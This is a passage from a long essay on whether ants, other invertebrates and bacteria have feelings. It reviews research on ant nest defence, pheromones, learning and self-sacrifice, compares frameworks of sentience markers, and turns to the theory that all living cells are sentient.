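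Differences between workers may also make the colony more accurate. Ants with different histories have different templates and make different mistakes. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* cites evidence that workers active outside the nest, who often meet neighbours, are more aggressive than workers inside it. In *Ants hold a grudge*, Mélanie Bey, Volker Nehring and colleagues argue that the colony's decision can be much more accurate than any one ant's.

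A colony can distinguish foreigners from nestmates more accurately than a single worker can. Suppose, using invented figures, that each worker attacks 70% of foreigners and mistakenly attacks 5% of nestmates. Ten workers inspect each newcomer, and the colony mobilises if at least three attack. If the workers' errors are independent, the colony mobilises against 99.8% of foreigners and only about 1.2% of nestmates. This resembles the pooling of unreliable readings that Moreno-Gámez and colleagues proposed for bacteria, and here too no individual has to know the group's decision.

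### Alarm odours in the ant brain

Hart and colleagues studied how alarm pheromones act inside a single ant by recording from the antennal lobe, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the scent neurons. In the clonal raider ant, this lobe contains about 500 glomeruli, small clusters where scent neurons connect with the rest of the brain.

The researchers bred ants whose scent neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active. They fixed each ant in place, cut a tiny window in its head and gave it five-second puffs of odour while a microscope scanned the whole lobe every 1.2 seconds. They tested 13 ants with four alarm pheromones. Clonal raider ants make two of these, and the other two come from ant species that clonal raider ants may meet when raiding.

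Even at the highest concentration, none of the four alarm pheromones activated more than six glomeruli in the typical ant. Hart had expected much of the lobe to respond, according to Rockefeller University's *World's first transgenic ants reveal how colonies respond to an alarm*. The three pheromones that cause panic all activated the same glomerulus, which the researchers named the "panic glomerulus, broad". The fourth didn't activate it, and usually made ants walk slowly away from the nest instead of panicking. The technique could have detected a wider response, because an ordinary odour, 3-hexanone, activated large areas of the lobe.

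Hart and colleagues suggest that a simple neural circuit is enough to turn the pheromone into alarm behaviour. That is plausible, but the experiment recorded only the scent neurons' signals as they entered the brain, not what the rest of the brain did with them, and the link between the glomerulus and panic is a correlation. Not all social insects seem to work this way. In honeybees, alarm pheromone activates a broad pattern of glomeruli with no sign of a dedicated set, according to *Olfactory Strategies in the Defensive Behaviour of Insects*.

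A few dedicated glomeruli could supply a reflex or a felt alarm equally well, so the narrow input doesn't show that the ants feel nothing. Human skin also has specialised nerve endings for damage, and people feel pain when these endings are active.

The recordings are more useful for explaining thresholds. In *Pheromone representation in the ant antennal lobe changes with age*, Hart, Lopes and colleagues (2024) compared two-week-old raider ants with two-month-old ones. When they released alarm pheromone into mixed-age colonies, the older ants left the nest sooner. Two glomeruli, including the one shared by the panic compounds, also responded more strongly in older ants. The older ants had smelled more alarm pheromone in their lives, so experience may account for part of the difference. Either way, workers in the same nest can respond differently to the same pheromone because their scent neurons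 differ.

### Dying for the nest

Some ants die defending the colony. When a worker of the Southeast Asian species *Colobopsis explodens* grapples with an enemy, it can tense its abdomen until the wall bursts, which kills the worker and covers the enemy in a sticky, toxic secretion. Laciny, Zettel and colleagues (2018) named the species after this behaviour in *Colobopsis explodens sp. n., model species for studies on "exploding ants"*.

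Colonies of the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* close the nest entrance at sunset. Tofilski and colleagues (2008), in *Pre-emptive defensive self-sacrifice by ant workers*, found that one to eight workers stay outside to finish the job, spending up to 50 minutes kicking sand into the hole until it is indistinguishable from the ground around it. In the researchers' experiments, only six of 23 ants left outside survived, according to Scientific American's *Sacrificial Ants*. Unlike the bursting ant, which dies facing an enemy, these workers die on evenings when nothing is attacking the nest.

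The evolutionary explanation for both is kin selection. A gene can spread by helping relatives who carry copies of it, even if it harms the individual that acts on it. The biologist William Hamilton expressed the condition as

**rb > c**

where *r* is the relatedness between the individual and those it helps, *b* is the number of extra offspring they have as a result, and *c* is the number the individual gives up. Most ant workers have few or no offspring, so *c* is tiny. If the colony's queen mated with one male, *r* between a worker and her mother's other daughters is 3/4. Suppose a worker would otherwise have had 0.1 offspring on average, and her death lets her mother produce one more daughter that goes on to found a colony. Then *rb* is 0.75, well above 0.1, and selection favours the sacrifice.

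The greater loss is usually the work that the dead ant would have done. A colony of 10,000 that loses five workers a night loses 0.05% of its workforce. If the colony is valued only by its number of workers, sealing the nest from outside benefits the colony when it prevents the colony's destruction on more than one night in 2,000. Francis Ratnieks, one of Tofilski's co-authors, made the same point without numbers in Discover's *Brazilian Ants Sacrifice a Few Relatives Each Day for the Greater Good*. Tofilski conjectured that the ants left outside might be old or sick, which would make the loss even smaller.

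The ant doesn't need a motive to do this, nor does it need to represent the colony's interests or know that it will die. It needs only an inherited tendency, favoured by selection, to keep kicking sand while the hole is open and the light is fading. Tofilski and colleagues called the behaviour "part of a deliberate strategy", in a passage that appears in Popular Science's *Four intense ways insects sacrifice themselves for the good of the colony*, but they were contrasting it with ants being trapped by accident. Fifty minutes of sand-kicking is good evidence that the ants weren't trapped by accident, but little evidence that they intended to die.

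Kin selection helps explain why human parents protect their children, yet parents also do so partly because they love them. A kin-selection explanation of nest defence therefore doesn't rule out a motive in ants. Evolution can produce the same behaviour through a feeling or through a mechanism without one, so self-sacrifice is weak evidence of whether an ant has feelings.

### Learning who the enemy is

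A few inherited rules and a template for the colony's odour would be enough to explain the behaviour described so far. Chittka and Rossi, in *Social cognition in insects*, argue that it is "no longer tenable" to explain complex colonies by hardwired routines alone. Nest defence provides some support for this.

Bey, Nehring and colleagues trained black garden ants (*Lasius niger*) in one-minute meetings on five consecutive days. Some ants met nestmates, some met aggressive ants from rival nest A, and some met aggressive ants from rival nest B (University of Freiburg, *Evolutionary biology*, 2025). The team then tested all of them against ants from nest A. Those that had already fought nest A were significantly more aggressive than both other groups. General irritability from fighting cannot explain this, because the ants that had fought nest B had just as much experience of fighting.

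In a second experiment, the researchers made some rivals passive by cutting off their antennae. Ants that had met only these passive rivals were significantly less aggressive in the later test than ants that had met aggressive ones. The hostility therefore depended on meeting the smell together with an attack. This is associative learning, in which an animal links a neutral signal to something that matters to it.

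In *Rapid Decision-Making*, by contrast, carpenter ants became less aggressive towards another colony after 18 to 24 hours of exposure to its odour with no enemy present. The species differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a foreign smell can come to provoke more or less aggression depending on what accompanied it.

It is less clear how much this learning matters in the wild. Such learning could explain the "nasty neighbour effect", in which ants fight nearby colonies more fiercely than distant ones. But Czaczkes, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Not dear neighbours*, found no correlation between aggression and the distance between colonies in *Lasius niger*.

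Nehring says the ants can "hold a grudge". The experiments support this in the sense that an ant's past fights with a colony make it more hostile to that colony later. They did not test for resentment, which a human grudge also involves. The behaviour requires memory and a nervous system that treats an attack differently from a harmless meeting. It may not require the attack to feel bad, since Waldhorn found that some simple forms of learning can occur unconsciously in people.

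### Ants after a lost battle

The Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel reported a broader change in 1902. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues summarise his account in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*. After losing a battle with another colony, ants fell into "hopeless abandon". They retreated, neglected their work and even ate their own brood, and they became less likely to fight again or to win if they did. Several defeats made this worse. Victory had the opposite effect, and winners sometimes took on physically superior enemies.

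If Forel was right, this is harder to explain as a reflex than a bite is. A reflex links one stimulus to one response, but here a single event changed how the ants fought, worked and cared for the young, and the change lasted after the enemy had gone. Human moods similarly affect many behaviours and can outlast their causes.

Still, these are old observations of whole colonies, and their behaviour after a defeat may have causes other than low morale. The colony may have lost its most aggressive workers, leaving those with high thresholds for fighting. The survivors may also be injured or short of food, which could be why they eat the brood. Testing Forel's interpretation would require defeating individual ants without injuring them, then comparing them with ants that had won or had not fought.

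Chittka and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea that insects are conscious, caution that a lasting change that makes an animal give up is not enough to show that it feels defeated. Animals that receive repeated shocks they cannot escape often stop trying, even when escape becomes possible. Researchers have produced this behaviour, which resembles despair, in headless cockroaches.

### Alarm and insensitivity in honeybees

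A honeybee experiment suggests that insects defending a nest might respond less to injury, much as people hurt in a fight sometimes notice the pain only afterwards. For *Alarm pheromone induces stress analgesia via an opioid system in the honeybee*, Núñez, Almeida and colleagues (1997) restrained foragers and measured how strong an electric shock had to be before they tried to sting. Bees that had first smelled isopentyl acetate, a main component of the sting alarm pheromone, needed a stronger shock. An injection of naloxone, a drug that blocks the effects of morphine in humans, counteracted the change. The researchers proposed that alarm activates the bee's own opioid system, which dulls its response to injury and makes it less likely to retreat.

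Rossi and colleagues later found, however, that the same chemical made European honeybees respond *more* to shocks. In their second experiment, for instance, bees responded more after exposure than they had the day before, although only about as much as unexposed bees. The 1997 study used Africanized bees, which are more defensive, and in those bees the effect depends on the dose. Isopentyl acetate increases their responses at 0.3 microlitres and reduces them at 2.5 microlitres or more. Rossi and colleagues used 6 microlitres and think that a larger dose might reduce the responses of European bees too. If so, bees might become less sensitive to shocks only when many of them are releasing pheromone, as in a mass attack.

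The "opioid system" is also doubtful. Insects have no genes for opioid peptides or their receptors (Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka, 2022, *Descending control of nociception in insects?*), so naloxone must have acted on something else. It may have acted on the receptors for allatostatins, a group of insect signalling molecules. *C-type allatostatins mimic stress-related effects of alarm pheromone on honey bee learning* reports that these receptors resemble opioid receptors.

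Even so, Gibbons and colleagues make a good case that insect brains can strengthen or weaken responses to damage. For example, a cockroach needs a stronger stimulus to flee after a parasitic jewel wasp stings a particular part of its brain. They think this control makes painful experience in insects at least plausible, because the human brain can regulate pain in a similar way.

But it could regulate nociception without any pain. Researchers have changed how much pain people report without changing their reflexes, and have also done the reverse. Bees cannot report pain, and Rossi and colleagues could not determine whether the pheromone altered a bee's perception of the shock or only its tendency to extend its sting. The measure is also awkward because alarm made stinging harder to trigger in 1997, although a defending bee ought to sting.

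Some effects of alarm pheromone last much longer than the smell. Urlacher, Frances and colleagues (2010), in *An alarm pheromone modulates appetitive olfactory learning in the honeybee*, found that for up to 24 hours after exposure, bees were worse at learning which odours came with food. So alarm puts a bee in a state that affects more than defence. This study was on bees, and it is an extrapolation to suppose that an alarmed ant is in a comparable state.

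### Can ants defend a nest without feeling anything?

Ants could coordinate nest defence without phenomenal experience. A stored odour, a volatile signal and workers with different response thresholds are enough to produce a rapid attack, keep it in proportion to the threat and let it end. The number of ants that join in is therefore weak evidence that any of them feels alarmed.

Learning and lasting states are better evidence of feeling, though still weak. Two ants from the same nest may respond differently to the same intruder because one has been attacked before by ants from the intruder's colony, and an alarmed bee may respond differently to food the next day. In humans, fear and pain make bad events memorable and shift priorities across many activities at once. Feeling is therefore a more plausible explanation for these changes than for the light of *V. fischeri*, which biologists can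 trace through a few molecules. But learning and changes of state could also occur without feeling. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to study what happens in individual ants, including ants that are far from any battle.

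## What would count as evidence of experience in an invertebrate?

An ant cannot report what it feels, so researchers look for markers, observable features whose presence raises the probability of experience. Some look for signs of pain, some for a demanding kind of learning, and some for a particular brain organisation. Others tabulate every feature that might be relevant. All of them give little or no weight to coordination.

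### Signs of pain

The best-known list of markers comes from a review for the UK government, which was deciding whether animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on over 300 studies and judged each group of animals against eight criteria:

1. **Nociceptors.** The animal has receptors that respond to damaging stimuli.
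2. **Integrative brain regions.** Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. **Connections.** Nerve pathways link the nociceptors to those regions.
4. **Chemical control.** Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own signalling molecules change its response to damage, in the way one would expect if they were changing how bad it felt.
5. **Trade-offs.** The animal weighs a threat against a possible reward, flexibly enough to suggest that it values both on a single scale.
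6. **Flexible self-protection.** It tends, guards or rubs the injured part of its body.
7. **Associative learning.** It links a neutral signal to something damaging, or learns a new way to avoid damage. Becoming more or less responsive through repeated exposure does not count.
8. **Valuing relief.** When injured, it learns to take a painkiller, prefers a place where it can get one, or puts the painkiller ahead of other needs such as food.

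The criteria revise a list that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991. One item on that list was a response to injury "functionally similar to the human response". Birch and colleagues thought this far too easy to satisfy, since humans pull a hand off a hot stove by reflex. Another item was having opioid receptors, which they thought too narrow because other molecules might regulate pain in invertebrates. Honeybees have no opioid system, but they could still meet the new fourth criterion if something else in the bee changes its response to damage in the right way.

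For each criterion, the reviewers stated how confident they were that the animals met it, from "no confidence" to "very high confidence". They then counted the criteria that an animal met with high or very high confidence:

| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Octopuses (7) |
| 5–6 | Strong | True crabs (5) |
| 3–4 | Substantial | Squid and cuttlefish (4) |
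| 2 | Some | Spiny lobsters (2) |
| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely | Nautiluses (1) |

A low count usually reflects a lack of research. Scientists have hardly studied nautiluses, for example, and the reviewers were never confident that a group failed a criterion. But they had picked animals that already seemed like good candidates. They note that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any.

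Counting criteria is a rule of thumb, as Birch and colleagues say, and it can mislead because the criteria overlap. An animal cannot have nerves connecting nociceptors to integrative brain regions unless it has both, so any animal that meets the third criterion also meets the first two. One fact about wiring therefore satisfies three criteria, enough for "substantial evidence". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of feeling invertebrates and 30% of unfeeling ones have this wiring. The likelihood ratio for all three criteria together is then 2. Treating them as independent signs with a ratio of 2 each would wrongly give 8.

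The behavioural criteria are more informative, and the eighth is probably the best, because an injured animal would have little apparent reason to seek out a painkiller if nothing hurt.

An ant that nursed its own damaged leg would meet one of the criteria, even if it were alone, but hundreds of ants rushing at an intruder do not meet any by doing so. The criteria are about pain, however, so an animal that had visual experiences but never felt pain could meet few of them.

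### Open-ended learning

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for experience of any kind, and their marker is a form of learning. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, called it unlimited associative learning. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define it by five features:

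- **Compound stimuli.** The animal can learn about a pattern of features, such as a black-and-yellow thing that buzzes and has a certain smell, as well as about single features.
- **Novel stimuli.** The pattern can be one that triggers no reflex and that the animal has never associated with anything good or bad.
- **Second-order conditioning.** What the animal has learned can support further learning. If a light has come to predict food, a tone that predicts the light can become attractive too, and so on up a chain.
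- **Trace conditioning.** The animal can link two events even if the first is over before the second begins.
- **Rewritable values.** If a food that used to be good becomes bad, the animal quickly changes how it treats whatever led to that food.

The learning is "unlimited" in the sense that no animal could live long enough to form all the associations it is capable of forming.

The argument that such an animal has experiences uses a method from research on the origin of life. Most people agree that something with a boundary, a metabolism, growth, reproduction and a few other properties is alive, even though they disagree about what life is. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single sign that all of these properties were present, and chose heredity with no practical limit on variation. Ginsburg and Jablonka apply the same method to consciousness, in two steps.

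The first step in the argument from unlimited associative learning is a list of eight hallmarks that most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for a living thing to have experiences. The animal shares information widely across its brain, perceives whole objects, attends selectively, represents the world and its own body, integrates information over time, evaluates things, acts through a body, and distinguishes itself from everything else. The second step is the claim that unlimited associative learning cannot evolve without all eight. For example, an animal couldn't learn about a buzzing striped object unless it combined the buzz and the stripes into one object.

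Some philosophers dispute the first step because they hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. On their view, an animal could have all eight hallmarks and feel nothing. An objection to the second step is that a computer might learn in an open-ended way with few of the hallmarks. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka reply that people would have designed the computer, so this kind of learning still could not have *evolved* without conscious animals. Their reply defends the claim about evolution, but it is less help in working out what feeling contributes to the learning, because the computer would be learning without it.

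Ordinary associative learning is a much weaker marker, and Ginsburg and Jablonka do not rely on it. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of their 2019 book, notes that people can learn a surprising amount about stimuli they do not consciously perceive. A few reports also describe associative learning in sea anemones, which have no central nervous system.

The black garden ants that became more hostile to a colony after fighting it arguably showed the first two features, because the smell of a rival colony is a blend of compounds and may well have been new to them. But the smell was present during the attack, so the ants did not have to link the two across a gap in time. The researchers did not test whether a second signal could come to predict the smell, or how quickly the hostility would reverse if the rivals turned peaceful. The experiment is therefore not evidence that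 the ants have all five features, though they may.

Quorum sensing falls far short of unlimited associative learning. A *V. fischeri* cell responds to autoinducers that its ancestors evolved to detect, so the signal is not novel and the cell does not have to learn anything. Unlimited associative learning counts in favour of experience when it is present, but its absence is not supposed to be evidence that the cell feels nothing.

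### The insect "midbrain"

The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron argue from the organisation of the brain. Their argument, in Klein and Barron (2016), *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, goes roughly as follows:

1. The vertebrate midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, combines the senses into a single model of the animal moving through space, with the animal at the centre.
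2. In humans, the midbrain is enough for the capacity for experience, even without the cortex, the brain's outer layer.
3. The insect brain builds the same kind of model, particularly in a region called the central complex.
4. So insects have the capacity for experience too.

Most of the criticism concerns the second premise, which comes from the neuroscientist Björn Merker. His main evidence was children born with most of the cortex missing. They turned towards things and seemed to recognise people and have emotions. But these children usually have some cortex left. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) point out in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that Merker recorded his impressions of five such children without scanning their brains or testing their senses systematically.

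Damage to the main visual area of the cortex poses another problem. People with this damage often report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess what is there better than chance. Their midbrain is intact, but apparently that isn't enough for them to see. Klein and Barron can reply that these people lose only some of the *contents* of experience, and that no particular part of the cortex seems essential to having experiences. This distinction is reasonable, but we would still need evidence that a person with no working cortex can have experiences.

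Hill (2016), in *Insects*, objects that the behaviours the midbrain can support are much more primitive than those that seem to depend on consciousness in people, and that insect behaviour only weakly resembles the latter. Mallatt and Todd Feinberg agree with Klein and Barron that insects are conscious and praise the way they apply Merker's ideas to insects. But they think some of those ideas are too controversial, and propose changes to strengthen the case.

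Key and colleagues conclude the opposite, that flies and insects with similar brains do not feel pain. They propose that a brain feels a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus, and that this awareness requires at least two layers of prediction. One circuit receives a copy of the incoming signal, predicts how the sensory pathway will respond, and corrects itself when it is wrong. A second circuit predicts the output of the first, using information from the rest of the brain. Key and colleagues find no such arrangement for damage signals in the fruit fly, but they concede that their model may be deficient and that knowledge of insect wiring may be incomplete. Anyone who doubts that feeling requires these layers of prediction has little reason to accept their conclusion.

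*The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) argues that the more easily any theory of human consciousness applies to animals such as insects, the weaker the evidence for it. The best evidence comes from healthy adults who can report their experiences. It supports the claim that a complete, working human brain is enough for consciousness, which doesn't help us decide whether insects are conscious. A theory with a less demanding condition, like Merker's, can apply to insects, but the evidence for it has to come from people who cannot report anything. Birch's argument seems right, and it also applies to Key and colleagues, since evidence that humans need a particular circuit for consciousness does not show that an animal with a very different brain needs it too.

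For nest defence, Klein and Barron's argument makes an ant walking home by itself more interesting than an ant joining an attack. Finding the way may require a model of the ant's own position, whereas a worker could join the attack by following a rising concentration of pheromone. The argument gives no support to experience in bacteria, which have no brain to do the modelling. (Whether a whole colony could have such a model is a separate question.)

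### A table of 53 features

Rethink Priorities tried to avoid choosing a theory. Its researchers listed 53 features that might indicate valenced experience and looked for each one in 18 groups of organisms. Twelve are invertebrates, including ants, honeybees, spiders and octopuses. The others are humans, cows, chickens, plants, protists (mostly single-celled organisms such as amoebae) and prokaryotes, which include bacteria. Where the researchers found direct evidence, they gave a rough probability that the organism had the feature, in four bands from "likely no" (0–25%) to "likely yes" (75–100%). Where they found none, they marked the feature "not observed" or "unknown".

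Ants and prokaryotes are most alike in the least demanding features. All 12 invertebrate groups, including ants, can move about and respond to potentially damaging stimuli. So can many bacteria, which swim away from harmful chemicals. Rethink Priorities counts such a response as nociception in a loose sense, and reserves the strict sense for organisms with identified nociceptors. Bacteria have no nerve cells, so they cannot have nociceptors or a brain region that works like a midbrain. Ants have brains, so they could have both, along with the more demanding forms of learning and decision-making that brains support.

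Ants therefore do much better than bacteria in this comparison, partly because many of the features come from the study of animals with nervous systems. Someone who thinks that single cells feel could fairly object that the anatomical features were not chosen to detect feeling in a cell. The objection is weaker for behaviours such as trading off risk against reward, which an organism could in principle show whatever it was made of.

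Rethink Priorities' main finding was that little was known. Across the invertebrates, it found no evidence either way in 43.6% of cases, and relatively strong evidence, positive or negative, in only 35.5%. The gaps were largest where evidence would have been most useful. The share of unknown cases was 76.7% for trade-offs, about 60% for responses to drugs, and 56% for behaviour that might reflect moods. Researchers had thoroughly documented that invertebrates move away from harmful things, but this behaviour is almost useless as a marker of experience.

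An "unknown" should not change the probability of experience. Treating it as a "no" makes little-studied animals look less sentient than well-studied ones. The table dates from 2019, and research has since filled some of the gaps. Ireland (2025), in *Six-legged suffering*, reports that when scientists applied the eight pain criteria to insects in 2022, flies and cockroaches met six, more than some of the crustaceans that British law now protects did.

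### How to test a marker

A feature is evidence of experience only if it is more common in things that have experience than in things that don't. There is no agreed sample of things without experience, but researchers can look for the feature in three cases where experience might be absent: people who report no awareness of the relevant stimulus, organisms with no nervous system (such as plants and microbes), and parts of an animal disconnected from the brain.

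The last check dates to the 19th century, when the physiologist Eduard Pflüger saw headless frogs move restlessly and tuck away a foot that he had pulled. He concluded that they felt discomfort and that feeling must occur below the brain. Most scientists since have concluded instead that the movements don't require feeling. Similarly, severed octopus arms pull away from pinches and acid but not from a gentle touch, so detecting damage and withdrawing from it are poor markers of experience.

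Psychologists have found something very like learned helplessness, the failure to avoid shocks after earlier ones that were inescapable, in the spinal cords of rats. This interests them because learned helplessness resembles despair, which makes it seem like a far better candidate for evidence of experience.

*Metaplasticity and behavior* describes an experiment in which researchers cut rats' spinal cords in the upper back, disconnecting the part that controls the hind legs from the brain. The next day they attached an electrode that monitored the position of one hind leg. Some rats got a shock to the leg whenever it hung down, and they soon learned to hold it up, which reduced the number of shocks. Other rats got the same pattern of shocks regardless of the leg's position, and did not learn to hold it up.

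When the experimenters later gave these second rats control over the shocks, they still failed to learn. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* reports that six minutes of uncontrollable shocks, about 180 in all, blocked learning for up to 48 hours. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* reports that the rats also failed when the experimenters tested the other leg, so the change must have been in the spinal cord and not in a tired or damaged muscle. Headless cockroaches, as the last section mentioned, also show a form of learned helplessness.

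This could mean either that the severed spinal cord feels helpless or that an animal can stop trying after uncontrollable shocks without feeling anything. People with a complete injury at this level report no sensation below the waist, which favours the second reading but does not prove it, since the cord itself cannot report anything. Birch does not rule out that disconnected spinal cords are conscious, and says only that it would be credulous to infer consciousness from their learning.

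Even so, helplessness loses most of its value as a marker. Anyone who thinks the severed spinal cord is unlikely to feel anything must accept that helplessness can probably occur without feeling, which lowers the likelihood ratio. This also weakens the argument from Forel's defeated ants.

Coordination fails all three checks:

- **In humans.** The muscle cells of the heart contract together about once a second, and people are mostly unaware of it.
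- **In microbes.** *V. fischeri* lights up together, and so do lifeless plastic beads.
- **Without a brain.** Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, describe cats with severed spinal cords that regained the ability to walk on a treadmill with their hind legs. It took weeks of training with the front of the body supported. The legs then stepped in coordination and adjusted when the treadmill changed speed.

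Parts that influence one another through a shared chemical, a nerve circuit or a mechanical link often synchronise, so we can infer little else about them from their synchrony.

Trade-offs are better evidence, but only if the test is demanding. Birch and colleagues call an animal's response to a harmful stimulus "flexible" if it can vary with the animal's situation. A cat's severed spinal cord comes close to meeting this definition, since a touch on the top of the paw makes the leg bend if it is swinging forward and straighten if it is moving back. Sea anemones also have some flexibility, because the presence of another anemone can inhibit a reflex. This is why the fifth criterion also requires a "common currency", a single scale on which the animal values different things.

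Suppose an animal will cross a hot surface for sugar, and doubling the sugar makes it accept five more degrees of heat. Suppose it will also accept five more degrees to get out of bright light. If it values everything on one scale, it should give up about as much sugar to escape the light as to avoid the extra five degrees. An animal with a separate rule for each pair of stimuli need not be this consistent, particularly for combinations its ancestors never met. Consistent choices would therefore be evidence that the animal brings information about damage, food and light together in one place and compares it there. Rethink Priorities points out that it is unclear how an animal could do this without centralised processing. In humans, conscious experience is associated with centralised processing, whereas spinal reflexes are local.

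This makes trade-offs better evidence than coordination, but they are far from conclusive. An engineer could build a robot that combined its readings of heat, sugar and light into one score, and few people would think it felt the heat. The honeybee's "defensive score" from the last section is a sum of this kind. A trade-off still raises the probability of experience, because creatures without feelings seem less likely to make one, even though they could.

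### Are the tests circular?

All these checks rely on earlier judgements about what is conscious. Researchers distrust helplessness as a marker because a severed spinal cord shows it, and they assume that the cord probably feels nothing. They take trade-offs more seriously partly because rats make them, and they assume that rats feel. If these assumptions are wrong, the markers are wrong too. For example, Key and colleagues argue that sensory maps cannot be enough for experience because they occur in the "non-feeling spinal cord" of mammals. Someone who believes that the spinal cord feels would reply that Key and colleagues are assuming the point in dispute.

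The problem is worst for the simplest organisms. Someone who believes that all living cells are sentient will not accept that a feature fails as evidence of experience because bacteria have it. Listing similarities between animals and people does not solve the problem either. The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 nerve cells, learns to avoid harmful things, as people do. Anyone who doubts that the worm feels has to explain which differences between worms and people matter, and Birch argues that this requires a theory of some sort. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) goes further, arguing that nobody yet knows how to approach the question scientifically because there are no precise measures of consciousness.

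The best reply is that one kind of test doesn't depend on assumptions about which animals feel. Researchers can compare conscious with unconscious perception *in the same person*, because people can report which stimuli they noticed. If an ability works only on the noticed ones, it is linked to experience at least in humans. Birch discusses three candidates:

- **Trace conditioning.** People hear a tone and, a second later, feel a puff of air at the eye. They learn to blink at the tone only if they are aware of how the two are related. When the tone overlaps with the puff, they seem to learn without such awareness, although one attempt to replicate this part failed.
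- **Rapid reversal learning.** People see arrowheads, sometimes masked so that they do not notice them, and then have to indicate which side of a screen a target is on. Masked arrowheads still nudge the response in the direction they point. But only people who consciously saw the arrowheads learned how they predicted the target's position, and adapted within 100 trials when the experimenters reversed the relationship.
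- **Learning across senses.** People may link a sight to a sound more easily when they are conscious of them. The evidence here is mixed, since one experiment seemed to show such learning with both stimuli unconscious, though some participants may have heard the sound without recognising the word.

Birch proposes looking for the whole cluster of three abilities in an animal, then trying to suppress it. If bees had all three, experimenters would present the same stimuli under masking or while distracting the bee. If the three abilities disappeared together while simpler learning survived, as in humans, that would be evidence both that the masking had worked and that the abilities depended on experience. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka make a related prediction, testable in humans, that people who report not having seen a stimulus should be unable to perform unlimited associative learning on it.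 The marker is not merely circular, because evidence that people could easily do this would count against it.

This reply is good but incomplete. The three abilities might vanish together in an unfeeling animal because they all need something other than experience that masking disrupts, such as a strong signal or short-term memory. A mask that only made the stimulus harder to detect would also make the animal fail difficult tasks before easy ones. Experimenters could reduce this worry by including simple learning tasks that are just as hard for the animal. Birch is right that critics who reject *any* evidence from cognition are objecting to the science of consciousness in general, including in humans, but someone who suspects that short-term memory explains the result is making a narrower objection. The link between an ability and experience might also hold in humans but not in bees, as Chandaria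 and colleagues warned about likelihood ratios in general.

Recent work has not closed this gap. *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) argues that even a convincing list of markers would leave open how and why insects have experiences, and that an approach without a theory "will always feel wanting". Chittka and colleagues are more optimistic about the evidence from insects, but they accept that formal certainty is impossible. The macaque version of masking gives some hope for similar tests in other animals, but a macaque's brain is far more like a human's than a bee's is.

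Masking could in principle help with ants, because an ant can learn and experimenters can vary what it detects. It is much less promising for bacteria. If a bacterium cannot do any of the tasks in the cluster, there is nothing for a mask to switch off, and failing those tasks would not show that the bacterium feels nothing. Supporters of bacterial sentience therefore have to argue from something other than these markers, such as what living cells have in common.

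## Are there good reasons to think bacteria are sentient?

The best-developed case for sentient bacteria comes from the psychologist Arthur Reber and colleagues. According to their Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC) theory, only living organisms have experiences, and all of them do, including bacteria, oak trees and each cell in a person's liver.

### The case for sentient cells

Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The CBC theory and its entailments*, start from the claim that bacteria learn, form stable memories, navigate, make decisions and anticipate events. Bacteria also form groups whose members cooperate and compete, and some cells put themselves at risk to support others in distress. The earliest fossils of life, at least 3.4 billion years old, are mats made by communities of microbes, so group living is about as old as any known life.

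They then argue that experience explains these abilities better than the alternatives. They find it "simply inconceivable" that a cluster of "dumb" genetic mechanisms could produce such a wide range. Each ability, such as learning, sensing or building colonies, would have needed its own mechanism, which evolved independently. If the first cells were already sentient and could make decisions, that would explain all of these abilities.

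Reber and colleagues' other main argument is that anyone who thinks experience began after bacteria evolved, say with the first birds, has to explain how creatures that felt something could descend from creatures that felt nothing. They call this the "emergentist's dilemma". They add that the usual answer, that experience needs a nervous system, is only a "proclamation", because nobody has identified what lets neurons, but not other cells, produce experience.

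The theory requires more for consciousness than information processing. A conscious system must also have a membrane, a cell-wide system for receiving and assessing information, and a memory that the cell can use. Reber and colleagues say that only living cells have all three. They reject integrated information theory partly because they think it would make a shaken beaker of sand conscious, since the grains interact as they sort themselves by size.

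The claim that each ability had to evolve independently is doubtful. *V. harveyi* detects autoinducers by passing phosphate groups from one protein to another, and many bacteria use a similar process to navigate. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni et al., 2021) places the navigation system in a large family of such circuits, which bacteria use to sense their environment. Genes can be duplicated and the copies modified, so a new ability need not evolve from scratch. Sentience would also not remove the need for mechanisms, since a bacterium that felt hungry would still need something to connect its hunger to the parts that make it swim.

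### What do these writers mean by "sentience"?

Reber and colleagues defend treating "sentience" and "cognition" as synonyms by saying that it avoids arguments over definitions. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio accepts that bacteria behave in remarkable ways but denies that they have "true consciousness". Reber and colleagues reply that this is a dispute about labels, not science. But the two sides disagree about whether a bacterium can suffer, which is a question about bacteria and not just about words.

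*All living organisms are sentient* (Reber, Baluska and Miller, 2022) describes valenced experiences as "feelings as states of preference". This could mean that these states feel good or bad, or only that the organism tends to move towards some things and away from others. Bacteria have preferences in the second sense, but so do heat-seeking missiles, so such preferences are not enough to show that bacteria are sentient.

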